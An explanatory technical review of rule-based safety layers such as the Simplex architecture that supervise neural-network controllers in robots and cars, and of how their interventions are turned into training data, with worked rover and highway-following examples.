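# Rule-based safety layers beside neural network controllers, and training the network on their decisions

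## How a rules layer supervises a neural network and how its decisions become labels

A rules layer is a program that sits between a neural network, called the learned controller, and the machine the network controls. It is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same output. It checks each action the network proposes, such as an acceleration or a dose of insulin, and can change or replace that action before it reaches the hardware. Each change or replacement is called an intervention. Most designs add a fallback controller, a simple and trusted program that acts when the rules layer rejects the network's action. Engineers have put rules layers on road vehicles, walking robots, aircraft and spacecraft, under many names, including safety cage, shield, monitor, safety filter and guard.

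When the rules layer intervenes, it logs the situation, the rule-breaking action the network proposed, and usually the action that replaced it. These entries are already almost in the form of training examples, so engineers use them to improve the network without labeling data by hand.

### The verification problem

A neural network can control a machine well and still be hard to verify, which means showing that it meets its safety requirements. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives several reasons to distrust networks in this role. Operating conditions drift away from those in the training data. Malicious changes to an input, too small for a person to notice, can produce a wrong output with high confidence. The graphics processors that run networks also have widely varying delays, and a late command, like a wrong one, can destabilise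 a machine.

Formal verification could prove that a network is safe, but *Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) calls it "not a practical reality" for large networks. Testing is not an adequate substitute, because commercial aviation defines an "extremely improbable" failure as roughly one in a billion flight hours, and a single aircraft would have to fly continuously for about 114,000 years to reach that total.

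An engineer can read a rule such as "brake if the stopping distance exceeds the free distance" and check it against the physics of braking. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains that this check stays manageable because the rules layer only enforces safety, so engineers do not have to verify how well it drives, and the work does not grow with the network. They also do not have to repeat the check when the network changes. Otherwise, each round of retraining would require certifying the whole machine again.

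### The Simplex architecture

The standard design predates today's neural networks. In the 1990s, Lui Sha, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, was working on factories that could not risk a software update. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant where researchers had found a better process and shown that it worked. The line manager refused to install it because the last change to the control code had stopped production. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi responded with the Simplex architecture, which lets new software run the plant while a trusted safety unit monitors the plant's state and can take back control. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over unless a controller keeps moving its base, and invited audience members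 to put bugs into the control software while it ran. They reported that the bugs could not make the control any worse.

Sha later explained the principle with a sorting program in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Suppose a programmer has a slow sorting routine that has been proved correct and a fast one that nobody can verify. The fast routine runs first, under a guard that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A short check then confirms that the output is in order. If the check fails or the fast routine exceeds its time limit, the slow routine sorts the items instead, so the result is correct whatever the fast routine does.

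Commands to a moving machine are harder to check, because there is often no way to tell whether they are correct. Sha instead uses a weaker test of whether the simple controller could still handle the machine's state after the command. He gives the working example of the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary controller based on control laws from the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the secondary one can stabilise.

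Simplex therefore has an advanced controller, a fallback controller and decision logic that selects between them. In the systems that matter here the advanced controller is a neural network, and the decision logic is the rules layer. Winther and Fredriksen set out what an engineer then has to show:

- that the monitor detects a departure from the set bounds and hands over control before the machine enters an unsafe state;
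- that the fallback controller, once it has control, can avoid an unsafe state;
- that neither the network nor the monitor can make the fallback controller fail.

Protecting the rules layer from failures in the network is partly a matter of computer engineering. Nesti and colleagues run the network under Linux and put the rules layer and the fallback controller in a separate compartment of the same chip, so that a crash or break-in on the network's side does not spread to them. This separation does not depend on how well the network drives.

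Early versions of Simplex disabled a failed controller until a person switched it back on, while newer ones return control automatically once the danger has passed. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the fallback controller in advance and relies on run-time checks instead. The quality of the network still matters, because, according to Hobbs and colleagues, a safety layer adds confidence but does not replace the need for some prior confidence in the main controller.

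### Recoverable states

The decision logic needs a boundary that triggers intervention while the forbidden event can still be prevented, because waiting for the event itself is always too late. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car has not hit anything, so it breaks no rule against collisions, but no controller can prevent the crash.

The rules layer's decision depends on whether the present state is recoverable, meaning that the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe from there. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) defines the recoverable states as the largest set of safe states from which the fallback controller's action always leads to another state in the set. The set depends on the fallback controller, so one that can only brake has fewer recoverable states than one that can also swerve.

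Their small simulated rover makes the idea concrete. It moves at up to 0.8 m/s, brakes at up to 1.6 m/s² and measures distances with 32 sensors spaced evenly around its edge. The fallback controller begins by braking as hard as it can until the rover stands still. From speed v with deceleration a, the stopping distance is

v² / (2a) = 0.8² / (2 × 1.6) = 0.2 m.

The designers want the rover to stop at least 0.2 m short of any obstacle. They add 0.01 m because an obstacle's nearest point may lie between two sensors, slightly closer to the rover than either reading shows. At full speed the rover needs 0.2 m to stop, so a state is recoverable only if the shortest sensor reading is at least 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.01 = 0.41 m. At half speed the stopping distance falls to 0.05 m and the threshold to 0.26 m.

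The rules layer must act before the reading drops below the threshold, so every tenth of a second it simulates the network's proposed action for one time step and checks whether the resulting state is still recoverable. At full speed the rover covers 0.08 m in a step. If it is heading straight for an obstacle and the network proposes to hold that speed, the rules layer rejects the action when the obstacle is less than 0.49 m away.

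The rover's network regains control only when the shortest reading is at least 0.81 m, a wider margin than the one for taking it away. This leaves room for several steps at full speed and prevents control from switching between the two controllers many times a second.

### Three ways to intervene

Suppose the rover is at full speed with an obstacle 0.45 m directly ahead, and the network proposes to hold speed. (The example is invented, but its numbers follow from the rover's parameters.) One step later the distance reading would be 0.37 m, which is too short, so the rules layer has to intervene.

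The rules layer can switch to the fallback controller, as Simplex does, and the rover then brakes at the full 1.6 m/s². This is abrupt, but it is simple to build and verify because the fallback action need not depend on what the network proposed.

In clipping, a gentler and weaker form of supervision, the rules layer cuts any action beyond a limit back to that limit. With a permitted range of −1 to 1, a proposal of 1.7 becomes 1. Hobbs and colleagues describe clipping as a way to keep commands within what the hardware can carry out, and it can also enforce a speed limit. But a fixed limit doesn't depend on the surroundings, so a cap of 0.8 m/s would let the rover's proposal through unchanged, whatever was in front of it. To help here, the limit would have to drop as the obstacle got closer.

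The remaining option is the smallest correction that restores safety. The rules layer searches for the action closest to the proposed one that still leads to a recoverable state:

minimise the distance between a′ and a, subject to a′ passing the safety check,

where a is the network's action and a′ the action the machine carries out. For the rover the answer is to brake at about 0.76 m/s², a little under half of full braking. The ride is smoother and the network keeps more of its influence. In exchange the rules layer must solve an optimisation problem at every step, and the designers need a description of the safe actions that makes this quick. The machine also ends up on the very edge of the recoverable set, with nothing to spare if the model is slightly off.

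*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared replacing an unsafe action with correcting it to the nearest safe one while a network is still learning. The study used reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial to gain more reward, on an inverted pendulum and a simplified quadrotor drone. Every method kept the machine safe, but replacement, the cruder technique, gave the best performance on average over five learning algorithms. Two benchmark tasks are thin evidence for cars or aircraft, but they count against the assumption that the least intrusive correction is also the best for training.

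Krasowski and colleagues also tested a scheme that removes unsafe actions from the network's options before it chooses. The network then never proposes an unsafe action, so the log contains no such proposal to use as a training example.

### From an intervention to a training example

The rover's near miss can enter a training set in more than one form. Suppose the target is 3 m away and the rules layer responds by switching to full braking.

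| Form | Situation | Action in the record | Number attached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrective label | 0.8 m/s, obstacle at 0.45 m, target at 3 m | brake at 1.6 m/s² | none |
| Penalty signal | the same | hold speed | −20,000 |
| Rule score | the same | hold speed | −0.04 m |

A corrective label pairs the situation with the action that the rules layer chose, and the network learns to copy that action. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it is fast because each example shows the network which action to copy. But the actions come from the fallback controller, which is crude by design. Phan and colleagues warn that a network trained on them learns to imitate that controller and may perform worse as a result. Corrective labels also violate the assumption, made by some reinforcement learning algorithms, that the network's current version produced every action in the training data. Krasowski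 and colleagues therefore expect such records to suit algorithms that can learn from another controller's actions.

The penalty signal keeps the network's own proposal and attaches a negative reward. In the rover's scheme, an ordinary step loses 1 point plus 20 for each metre between the rover and its target, so a permitted step from this position would lose 61. The rejected proposal loses 20,000. The rover never carries out that proposal, so a one-step simulation supplies the state that would have followed, for use in training. Phan and colleagues retrained the rover's network in this way while the fallback controller drove, and cut its rejected runs from 100 to 8 in 1,000. A penalty does not show the network the right action, which it still has to find by trial. A designer can add some guidance by making the penalty proportional to the size of the correction, so that a proposal that needed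 slight braking receives a smaller penalty than one that needed an emergency stop.

A rule score grades the action instead of rejecting it. The score in the table is the shortest sensor reading after one step minus the reading that a recoverable state requires: 0.37 − 0.41 = −0.04 m. Braking at 0.76 m/s² would score about zero, and full braking +0.04 m. This rover's designers did not train on such a score, but the technique is common. Researchers write a safety rule in formal logic, compute by how much a path satisfies or violates it, and use that margin as the reward. Every step gets a score, including the thousands without an intervention, so scores yield far more data than interventions do. However, the network may learn to maximise the score and nothing else. A rover trained only on the margin above would do best by parking in the most open part of the room. Krasowski and colleagues warn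 more generally that a hand-written reward can overlook fine details, and that a network may then learn unsafe behaviour that scores well.

The simplest way to log an intervention, which Krasowski and colleagues call naive, pairs the network's *proposed* action with the reward for the action the machine *carried out*. If the network proposes to hold speed but the fallback controller brakes and nothing goes wrong, the record wrongly credits "hold speed" with the harmless outcome. On their benchmarks, adding a penalty for each intervention improved training performance.

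### What the log leaves out

Most steps in a log carry no intervention, which means only that the rules layer found no violation. In Simplex, as Sha describes it, the decision logic rejects a command that might lead to instability and gives every other command "the benefit of doubt". A step without an intervention is therefore not necessarily an example of safe behaviour, because something may be wrong that the rules layer cannot detect.

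In the framework of Krasowski and colleagues, a proper safety check never passes an unsafe action, provided that the model behind it covers every safety-relevant aspect of the machine and its surroundings. The check may still reject a safe action, so some corrective labels train the network to be needlessly cautious. Hobbs and colleagues state that the guarantees are invalid when reality departs significantly from the model.

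A blind spot is a set of hazardous situations in which the rules layer does not intervene. For example, suppose the rover's floor is wet and its brakes deliver only half their rated deceleration. The stopping distance at full speed is now 0.4 m, and a state is recoverable only with 0.61 m of free space. The rules layer still assumes a dry floor and requires only 0.41 m. Every full-speed state with between 0.41 m and 0.61 m of free space is therefore in the blind spot.

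Sensors also leave blind spots. Neighbouring sensors on the rover point 11.25 degrees apart, and the 0.01 m allowance covers only obstacles that protrude a little into the gap, so a thin pole could stand undetected between two beams. The allowance was reasonable in the designers' test field, where every obstacle was at least half a metre across.

Designers may also leave a hazard outside the rules deliberately. For road vehicles and robots, they often settle for what Krasowski and colleagues call legal or passive safety, under which an unavoidable collision caused by somebody else does not count as the machine's failure. A rules layer built to that standard can work perfectly and still not intervene when another car runs a red light.

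Improving the network does not shrink any of these blind spots, because they come from the rules, the sensors and the model. If the network misses the same hazard as the rules layer, both fail and the log does not mark the failure. For example, if the thin pole is half a metre ahead of the rover, between two beams, and the rover is at full speed, the shortest reading is still 2 m, the sensors' maximum range. The network outputs a command to hold speed, and the rules layer passes it unchanged. There is no corrective label or penalty, and the rule score is 2 − 0.41 = 1.59 m, the highest possible at that speed, so the log entry is the same as one from an empty room.

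## Highway following with braking rules that also train the network

Following another car along a motorway is one of the simplest driving tasks, because the controller only has to respond to the car ahead and only operates the accelerator and brake. Researchers at the University of Surrey used this task for two early experiments in training a network on the interventions of a rules layer. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) turned interventions into corrective labels in *Safe Deep Neural Network-driven Autonomous Vehicles Using Software Safety Cages*. Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) kept the rules running during reinforcement learning and penalised the network for each intervention in *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*. Both experiments ran in simulation with networks that are tiny by present standards.

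### Two rules for braking

Both experiments use the same two rules. One uses time headway, the gap to the car ahead divided by the following car's speed. The other uses time to collision, the gap divided by the closing speed, which gives the time until the cars touch if neither changes speed.

Either measure alone would miss obvious dangers. When two cars travel almost bumper to bumper at the same speed, time to collision gives no warning because the gap isn't closing, yet the rear car could not stop in time if the front one braked. Headway covers that case, but it doesn't depend on the lead car's speed. At 30 m/s, a 60 m gap is a headway of 2 s whether the car ahead is also doing 30 m/s or standing still.

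Kuutti and colleagues started from published risk thresholds and tuned them to prevent collisions with as few unnecessary interventions as possible. Each rule converts its time into a minimum brake setting from 0 (no braking) to 1 (full braking).

| Headway h | Minimum braking | Time to collision t | Minimum braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 1.6 s | 0 | above 2.5 s | 0 |
| 1.0 to 1.6 s | 1.0 − 0.5h | 1.5 to 2.5 s | 1.25 − 0.5t |
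| 0.5 to 1.0 s | 1.5 − h | 1.0 to 1.5 s | 2.0 − t |
| 0.5 s or less | 1 | 1.0 s or less | 1 |

The car then applies the largest of three values, namely the two minimums and the braking that the network proposes:

b = max(b_headway, b_collision, b_network).

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s, 36 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s. Its headway is 36 / 30 = 1.2 s, which gives a minimum braking level of 1.0 − 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.4. Its time to collision is 36 / 10 = 3.6 s, which gives a minimum of 0. The rules therefore require 0.4 of full braking. If the network outputs 0.1, the car brakes at 0.4 and logs an intervention. An output of 0.6 already meets the requirement, so the car applies it unchanged.

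Here the headway rule alone sets the minimum braking. Behind much slower traffic, the time-to-collision rule sets it instead. If the lead car is moving at 5 m/s and the gap is 50 m, the headway of 1.67 s requires no braking, but the time to collision is 2 s, which raises the minimum braking to 0.25.

This is clipping with a limit that moves with the traffic. It leaves the network in charge of everything except braking too little.

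### Interventions as labels

The 2019 method had three stages: supervised training, a test drive with the rules switched on, and retraining on the interventions.

For the supervised stage, Kuutti and colleagues recorded two hours of driving by the standard driver model in IPG CarMaker, a commercial vehicle simulator. The driver model aimed for a headway of 2 s on a dry road, behind a car that never accelerated or braked harder than 2 m/s². The network learned to copy the driver model, taking the headway, the relative speed, and its own car's speed and acceleration as inputs and producing a single pedal value. Kuutti and colleagues trained two versions, a deep network with three layers of 50 neurons and a shallow one with a single layer of 10. They made the shallow network perform poorly on purpose so that the rules would have something to correct.

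The test drives lasted ten hours for each network and included conditions absent from the training data. Road grip varied, and about once an hour the lead car braked hard, at 3 to 6 m/s². The deep network drove without any interventions. The shallow network handled ordinary traffic, but when the lead car braked hard, the network began to slow and then accelerated into the lead car.

In the last stage, the researchers added the interventions to the original training set and trained the shallow network for another 100,000 steps, a tenth as many as in its original training. They then repeated the ten-hour test.

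| Shallow network, ten hours | Crashes | Commands changed | Shortest headway | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules off | 6 | none | 0 s | 0 m |
| Rules on | 0 | 360 | 0.78 s | 7.3 m |
| Rules on, after retraining | 0 | 198 | 1.15 s | 13.1 m |

The 360 changed commands add up to 14.4 seconds of driving and provided about one label for every 800 examples in the original training set. Interventions still fell by 45 percent, but Kuutti and colleagues named the imbalance as a problem for later work.

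The table does not include results for the retrained network with the rules off, which would show what the network had learned. The rules layer still overrode 198 of the retrained network's commands, some of which might have led to a crash. There was also no comparison network trained for the extra 100,000 steps without the new labels, so longer training may account for part of the gain. The labels record only the minimum braking that the rules require, so Phan and colleagues' warning about copying a crude controller applies here too.

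### The same rules during reinforcement learning

Kuutti and colleagues considered the separate retraining stage the main limitation of their earlier method. In 2021 they had the network learn while it drove, with the rules layer active throughout. The reward was highest at a headway of 2 s, and 0.1 was subtracted for every time step with an intervention. A well-driven full five-minute episode earned about 7,500 points over 7,500 steps, so the penalty was about a tenth of the reward for a good step. This penalty is mild compared with the 20,000 points that the rover lost for a rejected proposal.

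Training ran for 5,000 episodes. To save time, a second neural network did most of the simulator's work, having learned how the car responds to its pedals from 45 hours of simulated driving. The final road tests ran in CarMaker itself.

A large network trained without the rules crashed 30 times while learning. With the rules and the penalty, it never crashed and reached the top reward sooner. With the rules but no penalty, it took longer to reach that reward. All three versions ended at the same reward, so this network could learn the task without the rules, which only made its training safer and faster.

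The researchers then repeated the training, again with deliberately poor settings, on a small network with one layer of 50 neurons and no memory of earlier time steps. They tested every network with the rules switched off, which matters because a network trained behind a rules layer can come to depend on it. Each network drove 120 episodes, up to ten hours in total.

| Network and training | Crashes in 120 tests | Shortest headway | Smallest gap |
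|---|---|---|---|
| Large, without rules | 0 | 1.53 s | 15.3 m |
| Large, with rules | 0 | 1.69 s | 13.4 m |
| Small, without rules | 120 | 0 s | 0 m |
| Small, with rules | 0 | 0.79 s | 5.8 m |

The small network gives the clearest result in either experiment. It crashed in every test when trained alone, but never when trained with the rules, even though it was tested without them. Kuutti and colleagues argue that an untrained network takes almost random actions, and that the rules block the dangerous ones and keep the car in situations from which the network can learn something useful. A crash also ends the episode, so a network that keeps crashing gets little practice at ordinary following.

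The network avoided collisions but did not learn to drive within the rules. At a headway of 0.79 s, the rules would have required 71% of full braking, so the rules layer would still have intervened if it had been on.

For the large network, training with the rules raised the shortest headway from 1.53 to 1.69 s but reduced the smallest gap from 15.3 to 13.4 m. Both can be true because headway depends on speed as well as distance. If the headway never fell below 1.69 s, the car was doing at most 7.9 m/s when the gap was 13.4 m, and a slow car needs less room. Kuutti and colleagues do not regard the headway difference as significant by itself, since neither network crashed. The difference is still suggestive, because the headway rule starts to brake at 1.6 s. Over ten hours, the network penalised for interventions during training never came close enough to trigger that rule, whereas the other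 network did, at least briefly.

In a harder test, an adversarial network drove the lead car and earned more reward for a smaller headway. Both large networks kept a safe distance from it, and the one trained with the rules varied much less from run to run. The small network trained without the rules kept crashing. The small network trained with them avoided collisions, but its headway shrank considerably when the adversary could slow to 12 m/s instead of 17 m/s.

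### Friction and the other lanes

The two rules use only the gap, the car's own speed and the closing speed, so they don't account for other factors, such as how slippery the road is.

The friction coefficient μ relates tyre grip to the car's weight and limits braking to about μ × 9.81 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v is v² / (2 × μ × 9.81), so a car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 46 m to stop when μ is 1.0 and about 115 m when μ is 0.4. The rules use the same thresholds at both friction levels.

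Suppose the obstacle is a stationary car. At 30 m/s, neither rule requires braking until the time to collision falls to 2.5 s, when the obstacle is 75 m away. On the slippery road, full braking would have to start 40 m earlier to avoid a collision. Full braking from 75 m would leave the car hitting the obstacle at about 18 m/s, and the rules start with much gentler braking. Their thresholds are fixed times, unlike the rover's threshold, so on a slippery road the car can leave the recoverable states before either rule intervenes.

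The Surrey tests varied friction between 0.4 and 1.0. In one emergency stop from 2019, at a friction of 0.5, the shallow network crashed without the rules but not with them. In 2021 the rules also prevented every collision in 5,000 training episodes drawn from the same range. But neither paper breaks its results down by friction, and neither tested the rules against a stationary obstacle, which would have exposed the weakness of the fixed thresholds. In both papers the lead car never went slower than 17 m/s while the rules were on, which makes the problem far easier. At a friction of 0.4, a car that slows from 30 to 17 m/s behind a lead car holding 17 m/s closes the gap by only about 22 m, and the headway rule begins to act at 48 m.

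The simulated road had one lane and two cars, so the tests did not cover traffic in other lanes. Neither rule responds to a car moving over from the next lane until it becomes the car ahead. If it enters 20 m ahead while both cars are travelling at 30 m/s, the required braking jumps from 0 to 0.83 in one time step. The rules also do not account for any car behind when this happens.

Like the rules layer, the networks had no information about other lanes, so neither could detect a hazard approaching from the side. All four of the networks' inputs described the car itself and the one ahead. Kuutti and colleagues left steering and objects in other lanes to future work. The networks did have an indirect clue to grip, because one input was the car's own acceleration. The 2019 networks, trained only on dry roads, still followed well at a friction of 0.55.

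### A left turn across traffic

*A Safety-Critical Decision Making and Control Framework* (Aksjonov and Kyrki, 2022), from Aalto University in Finland, applied a similar arrangement to a hazard that the Surrey rules could not detect, a car on a crossing path. In the simulation, a car turns left at a junction while another car with right of way approaches from the opposite direction. The network controls the turning car's accelerator and has to decide whether to cut across or give way, preferably without stopping in the middle of the junction.

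The rules layer is an emergency brake. It finds the point where the car's path crosses another car's and divides each car's distance to that point by its speed. If the two arrival times are too close for the car to cut across, it calculates the distance needed to stop and brakes once the car is within that distance of the crossing point. During training the brake protects the car, and each activation subtracts 25 points from the network's reward. The rest of the reward depends on speed, lane-keeping and gentle acceleration.

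Aksjonov and Kyrki show three runs by the trained network, one cutting across and two giving way. The brake stays at zero in all three, so the network drove on its own. They then trained another network without the 25-point penalty. When that network had to give way, it still set off the emergency brake, and the car stopped abruptly.

Removing the penalty apparently did more harm here than at Surrey, where it only slowed learning, probably because the rest of the reward was different. The Surrey networks earned the most reward at a headway of 2 s, well outside the braking bands, so the reward discouraged interventions even without a penalty. The Aalto reward favoured speed, and a network that drove fast and left the braking to the rules layer could still score well. Both findings rest on very few training runs, and Aksjonov and Kyrki plot individual drives but don't count crashes over many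 drives.

This rules layer does not account for friction either, because its stopping distance assumes a fixed deceleration. At 5 m/s², the paper's comfort limit, a car travelling at 25 km/h needs 4.8 m to stop, but it cannot brake that hard on a road with a friction coefficient below about 0.5. The paper acknowledges that the method relies on an accurate design of the safety controller and the logic that switches to it.

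### Later work on lanes and grip

Newer systems have extended the rules to cover sideways motion. *LA-RL* (2025) trains a highway driving network with reward terms for time to collision in the car's own lane, the lane it is moving into and the neighbouring lane. It also adds safety constraints on forward and sideways motion.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (Yan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses rules that check the distance to four vehicles, the ones ahead and behind in the current lane and in the next lane. The rules shape the reward, and they also filter the network's choices in both training and use. If the rules reject an action, the system tries other networks, up to 11 in all, that have fewer actions to choose from, until one produces an acceptable action.

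This work tests the system against neighbouring cars that can swerve into its lane at close range, which the Surrey road could not provide. In ordinary two-lane traffic the system completed every episode without a collision, and with swerving cars it avoided collisions in 92.9 percent of episodes. On a wider road, the same kind of disturbance raised collisions from zero to 13.4 percent of episodes. A comparison system, closer to the Surrey design, hands control to a rule-based driver when the network behaves unsafely. Its share of collision-free episodes fell from 89.1 to 78.1 percent in the two-lane tests. Adding the other lanes to the rules evidently helps, but a rule that checks present distances can still act too late when another driver moves suddenly. Yan and colleagues also capped the car's speed at 10 m/s, a third of the speed in the examples above, and their safe distance assumes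 braking at 6 m/s² on any surface.

*VLM-CASE* (2026) studies grip directly. It uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, to help adapt a car's safety limits to its surroundings. The underlying controller is conventional, so the results concern the limits and not a learned driver. On simulated snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, the car completed 6 of 18 runs with fixed limits and all 18 with adaptive limits. The two versions performed almost equally on dry and wet roads. The failures happened with no other car present, when the car took bends too fast and slid out of its lane. Headway and time to collision would not have shown any danger, because both require a vehicle ahead.

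Knowing the friction may not be enough to prevent a collision if the information arrives late. *Policy Library CBF* (2026) sets up a highway where the friction estimate changes only after the car has entered a slippery stretch with obstacles in it. Stopping is a sound fallback on the normal surface, but on the slippery one the tyres may not have enough grip for the car to avoid an obstacle by braking alone. The fallback controller then needs another option, such as steering around the obstacle.

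The rules layer can also learn while the network stays unchanged. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies a filter to a trained cruise-control network whose car no longer responds as it did in training. The filter compares the car's predicted and actual motion and adjusts its safety margins accordingly. It kept 94.3 percent of episodes safe, 19.9 percentage points more than a filter with the original margins, and it corrected the network slightly less often.

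*Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses takeovers both to protect the car and to supply training data, as the Surrey work does, but replaces the fixed rules with a learned estimate of danger. When the estimate passes a shifting threshold, an expert controller takes over, and the network trains on what the expert does. This trigger could respond to hazards that no rule covers, but because it is learned, it brings back the verification problem that the rules layer was meant to avoid.

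## Retraining a controller after each takeover by its fallback

The Surrey researchers retrained their 2019 network only after its test drive had ended. The Neural Simplex Architecture, the design behind the rover example, retrains the network while the fallback controller is still driving. In the original Simplex architecture, a takeover protected the machine but left the faulty controller unchanged, so it could repeat its mistake once it regained control. Phan and colleagues wanted the network to improve before it resumed control.

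The network can be retrained on the fallback controller's actions or on its own proposals with a penalty. Phan and colleagues compared the two and firmly favoured penalised proposals. Two later designs used the fallback's actions, also with reported success.

### One takeover, step by step

A takeover starts when the network proposes an unrecoverable action, meaning one that leads out of the recoverable states. The rules layer can test for this by simulating one step, as on the rover. If the model of the machine is uncertain, the layer can instead compute every state that might follow and check that all of them are recoverable. With less computation, it can shrink the recoverable set by the furthest the machine can move in one step, and reject every action once the machine is outside the smaller set.

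While the fallback controller drives, the network keeps running in the background and proposes an action for the machine's real state at each step. The one-step simulation and the reward formula then complete a training sample with four parts:

(real state, network's proposal, simulated next state, reward).

The learning algorithm then updates the network, and the cycle repeats at the next step. The fallback controller's actions never enter the training data.

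In the earlier invented near miss, the rover is at full speed 0.45 m from an obstacle and the fallback controller is braking. At every step, the network's proposed command is to hold the rover's current speed.

| Time since takeover | Speed | Free distance | Distance one step later at that speed | Distance required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0.80 m/s | 0.450 m | 0.370 m | 0.410 m |
| 0.1 s | 0.64 m/s | 0.378 m | 0.314 m | 0.338 m |
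| 0.2 s | 0.48 m/s | 0.322 m | 0.274 m | 0.282 m |
| 0.3 s | 0.32 m/s | 0.282 m | 0.250 m | 0.242 m |

The proposals in the top three rows fall short of the required distance, so each receives the reward of −20,000. The proposal in the last row passes and receives an ordinary reward. One near miss therefore produces three heavily penalised samples at slightly different speeds and distances, even though the rover was braking safely throughout.

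Phan and colleagues tried several variants of this procedure and found that retraining was more stable when it began with the samples from the network's original training and gradually replaced them with new ones. It also helped to add random noise to the background proposals and to keep collecting samples while the network was in control. They give no figures for these comparisons.

The rover's network regains control once every obstacle is far enough away, whether or not the retraining has worked. On two other machines, an inverted pendulum and an insulin pump, the rules layer simulates the current network for ten time steps and hands back control only if none of the network's actions would trigger another takeover. A poorly chosen hand-back condition may cause frequent switching, but it doesn't endanger the machine, because the rules layer keeps checking every action.

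### Penalised proposals against substituted actions

Phan and colleagues compared the two kinds of data by training networks from scratch on the pendulum, a pole hinged to a motorised cart. The cart had to stay within 1 m of the centre of its track and below 1 m/s, and the pole within 15 degrees of upright. The fallback controller multiplied the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn each by a fixed number, then added the results to get a motor voltage.

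In one training scheme, the fallback controller's action replaced each unrecoverable action the network proposed. The learner recorded the replacement, and the run continued. In the other, the learner recorded the network's proposal with a penalty, and the fallback controller brought the run to a safe end without contributing any samples. Phan and colleagues trained networks under each scheme with two reinforcement learning algorithms, DDPG and TRPO, for a million time steps. They tested each network alone from the same 1,000 random starting states. A test run lasted up to 500 steps and ended early if the network proposed an unrecoverable action.

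| Training data after an unrecoverable proposal | Algorithm | Test runs with an unrecoverable action | Average run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback controller's action | TRPO | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 steps |
| Fallback controller's action | DDPG | 1,000 of 1,000 | 15 steps |
| Network's own proposal, penalised | TRPO | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps |
| Network's own proposal, penalised | DDPG | 0 of 1,000 | 500 steps |

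Some researchers replace a rejected action with a random recoverable one, so Phan and colleagues trained two more networks that way. Both failed in every run. The published rewards for these two networks look unreliable, because one is listed as earning 183 points in fewer than two steps when no step can earn more than 10. The count of failed runs does not depend on those rewards.

The likely cause is that the networks trained on substituted actions had no examples of actions to avoid. DDPG, for example, trains a second network, called the critic, to estimate how much reward will follow from an action, and the controller shifts towards the actions that the critic rates highest. If the data contain only recoverable actions, the critic's ratings of all other actions have no data to support them. Some of those ratings will be too high, and the controller will move towards actions that the rules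 layer rejects.

The pendulum's reward probably made this worse. Each step earns 10 points, minus deductions for the cart's speed and the pole's tilt, but the deduction for a 15-degree tilt is only 0.03 points. Apart from the penalty, almost nothing in the data showed that a leaning pole was dangerous. The penalty was a reward of zero and the end of the run, rather than a large negative number as on the rover. Ending the run was severe enough, because a network that failed at the start lost as much as 5,000 points.

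The choice of algorithm does not explain the failures. DDPG can learn from another controller's actions, yet it failed as completely as TRPO, which is poorly suited to doing so.

The score of 1,000 to 0 is less decisive than it looks because it comes from one simple machine and apparently one training run for each combination. Only the penalised runs stopped at a bad proposal and restarted elsewhere, so the schemes also differed in more than their samples.

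More importantly, Phan and colleagues did not test plain supervised copying, in which the network adjusts its output directly towards the recorded action. Copying does not need bad examples, because it has no critic whose ratings could be wrong. The pendulum's fallback controller is a weighted sum of four numbers, which a small network could reproduce almost exactly, and an exact copy would never leave the recoverable states. The experiment therefore does not show that corrective labels are useless. The Surrey network learned by copying and needed fewer interventions afterwards.

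The stronger objection to copying the fallback controller is that the network would perform poorly. Once the rover has stopped, the fallback turns it to a random safe heading and drives it until the network can take over again. The fallback never searches for the target, so a network that copied it perfectly would be safe but would wander around the room.

### What retraining achieved

Phan and colleagues started with a rover network that had already trained for five million time steps. They ran it from 10,000 random starting points with the rules layer on. The fallback controller took over in 456 of those runs and drove for 70,974 steps in total, with one network update for each step. The researchers also saved copies of the network partway through retraining. As a control, they continued the original training for up to three million more steps. They tested each version without the rules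 layer, again over 1,000 runs.

| Rover network | Runs with an unrecoverable action | Runs out of time | Targets reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 100 | 35 | 865 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 |
| About 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 |
| 71,000 more steps of original training | 108 | 224 | 668 |
| 1 million more steps of original training | 108 | 78 | 814 |
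| 3 million more steps of original training | 78 | 43 | 879 |

The control runs show that additional ordinary training would not have helped as much. Phan and colleagues attribute the difference to where the samples come from. Ordinary training starts each run at a random place, often far from any obstacle. Retraining happens during takeovers, so its samples concentrate at the edge of the recoverable set, where the network's mistakes matter.

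The network also reached 105 more targets than before. The exact figures in the table should be read with some caution, because a single network's performance can swing widely during training. Another 71,000 steps of ordinary training cut the targets reached from 865 to 668, so the final figure of 8 could partly reflect a good moment to stop. The 12 obstacles also stayed in the same places during training, retraining and testing, so the experiment shows that the rover learned to avoid its remaining mistakes in one familiar room. Even there, the network proposed an unrecoverable action in about one run in 125, so it still needed the rules layer.

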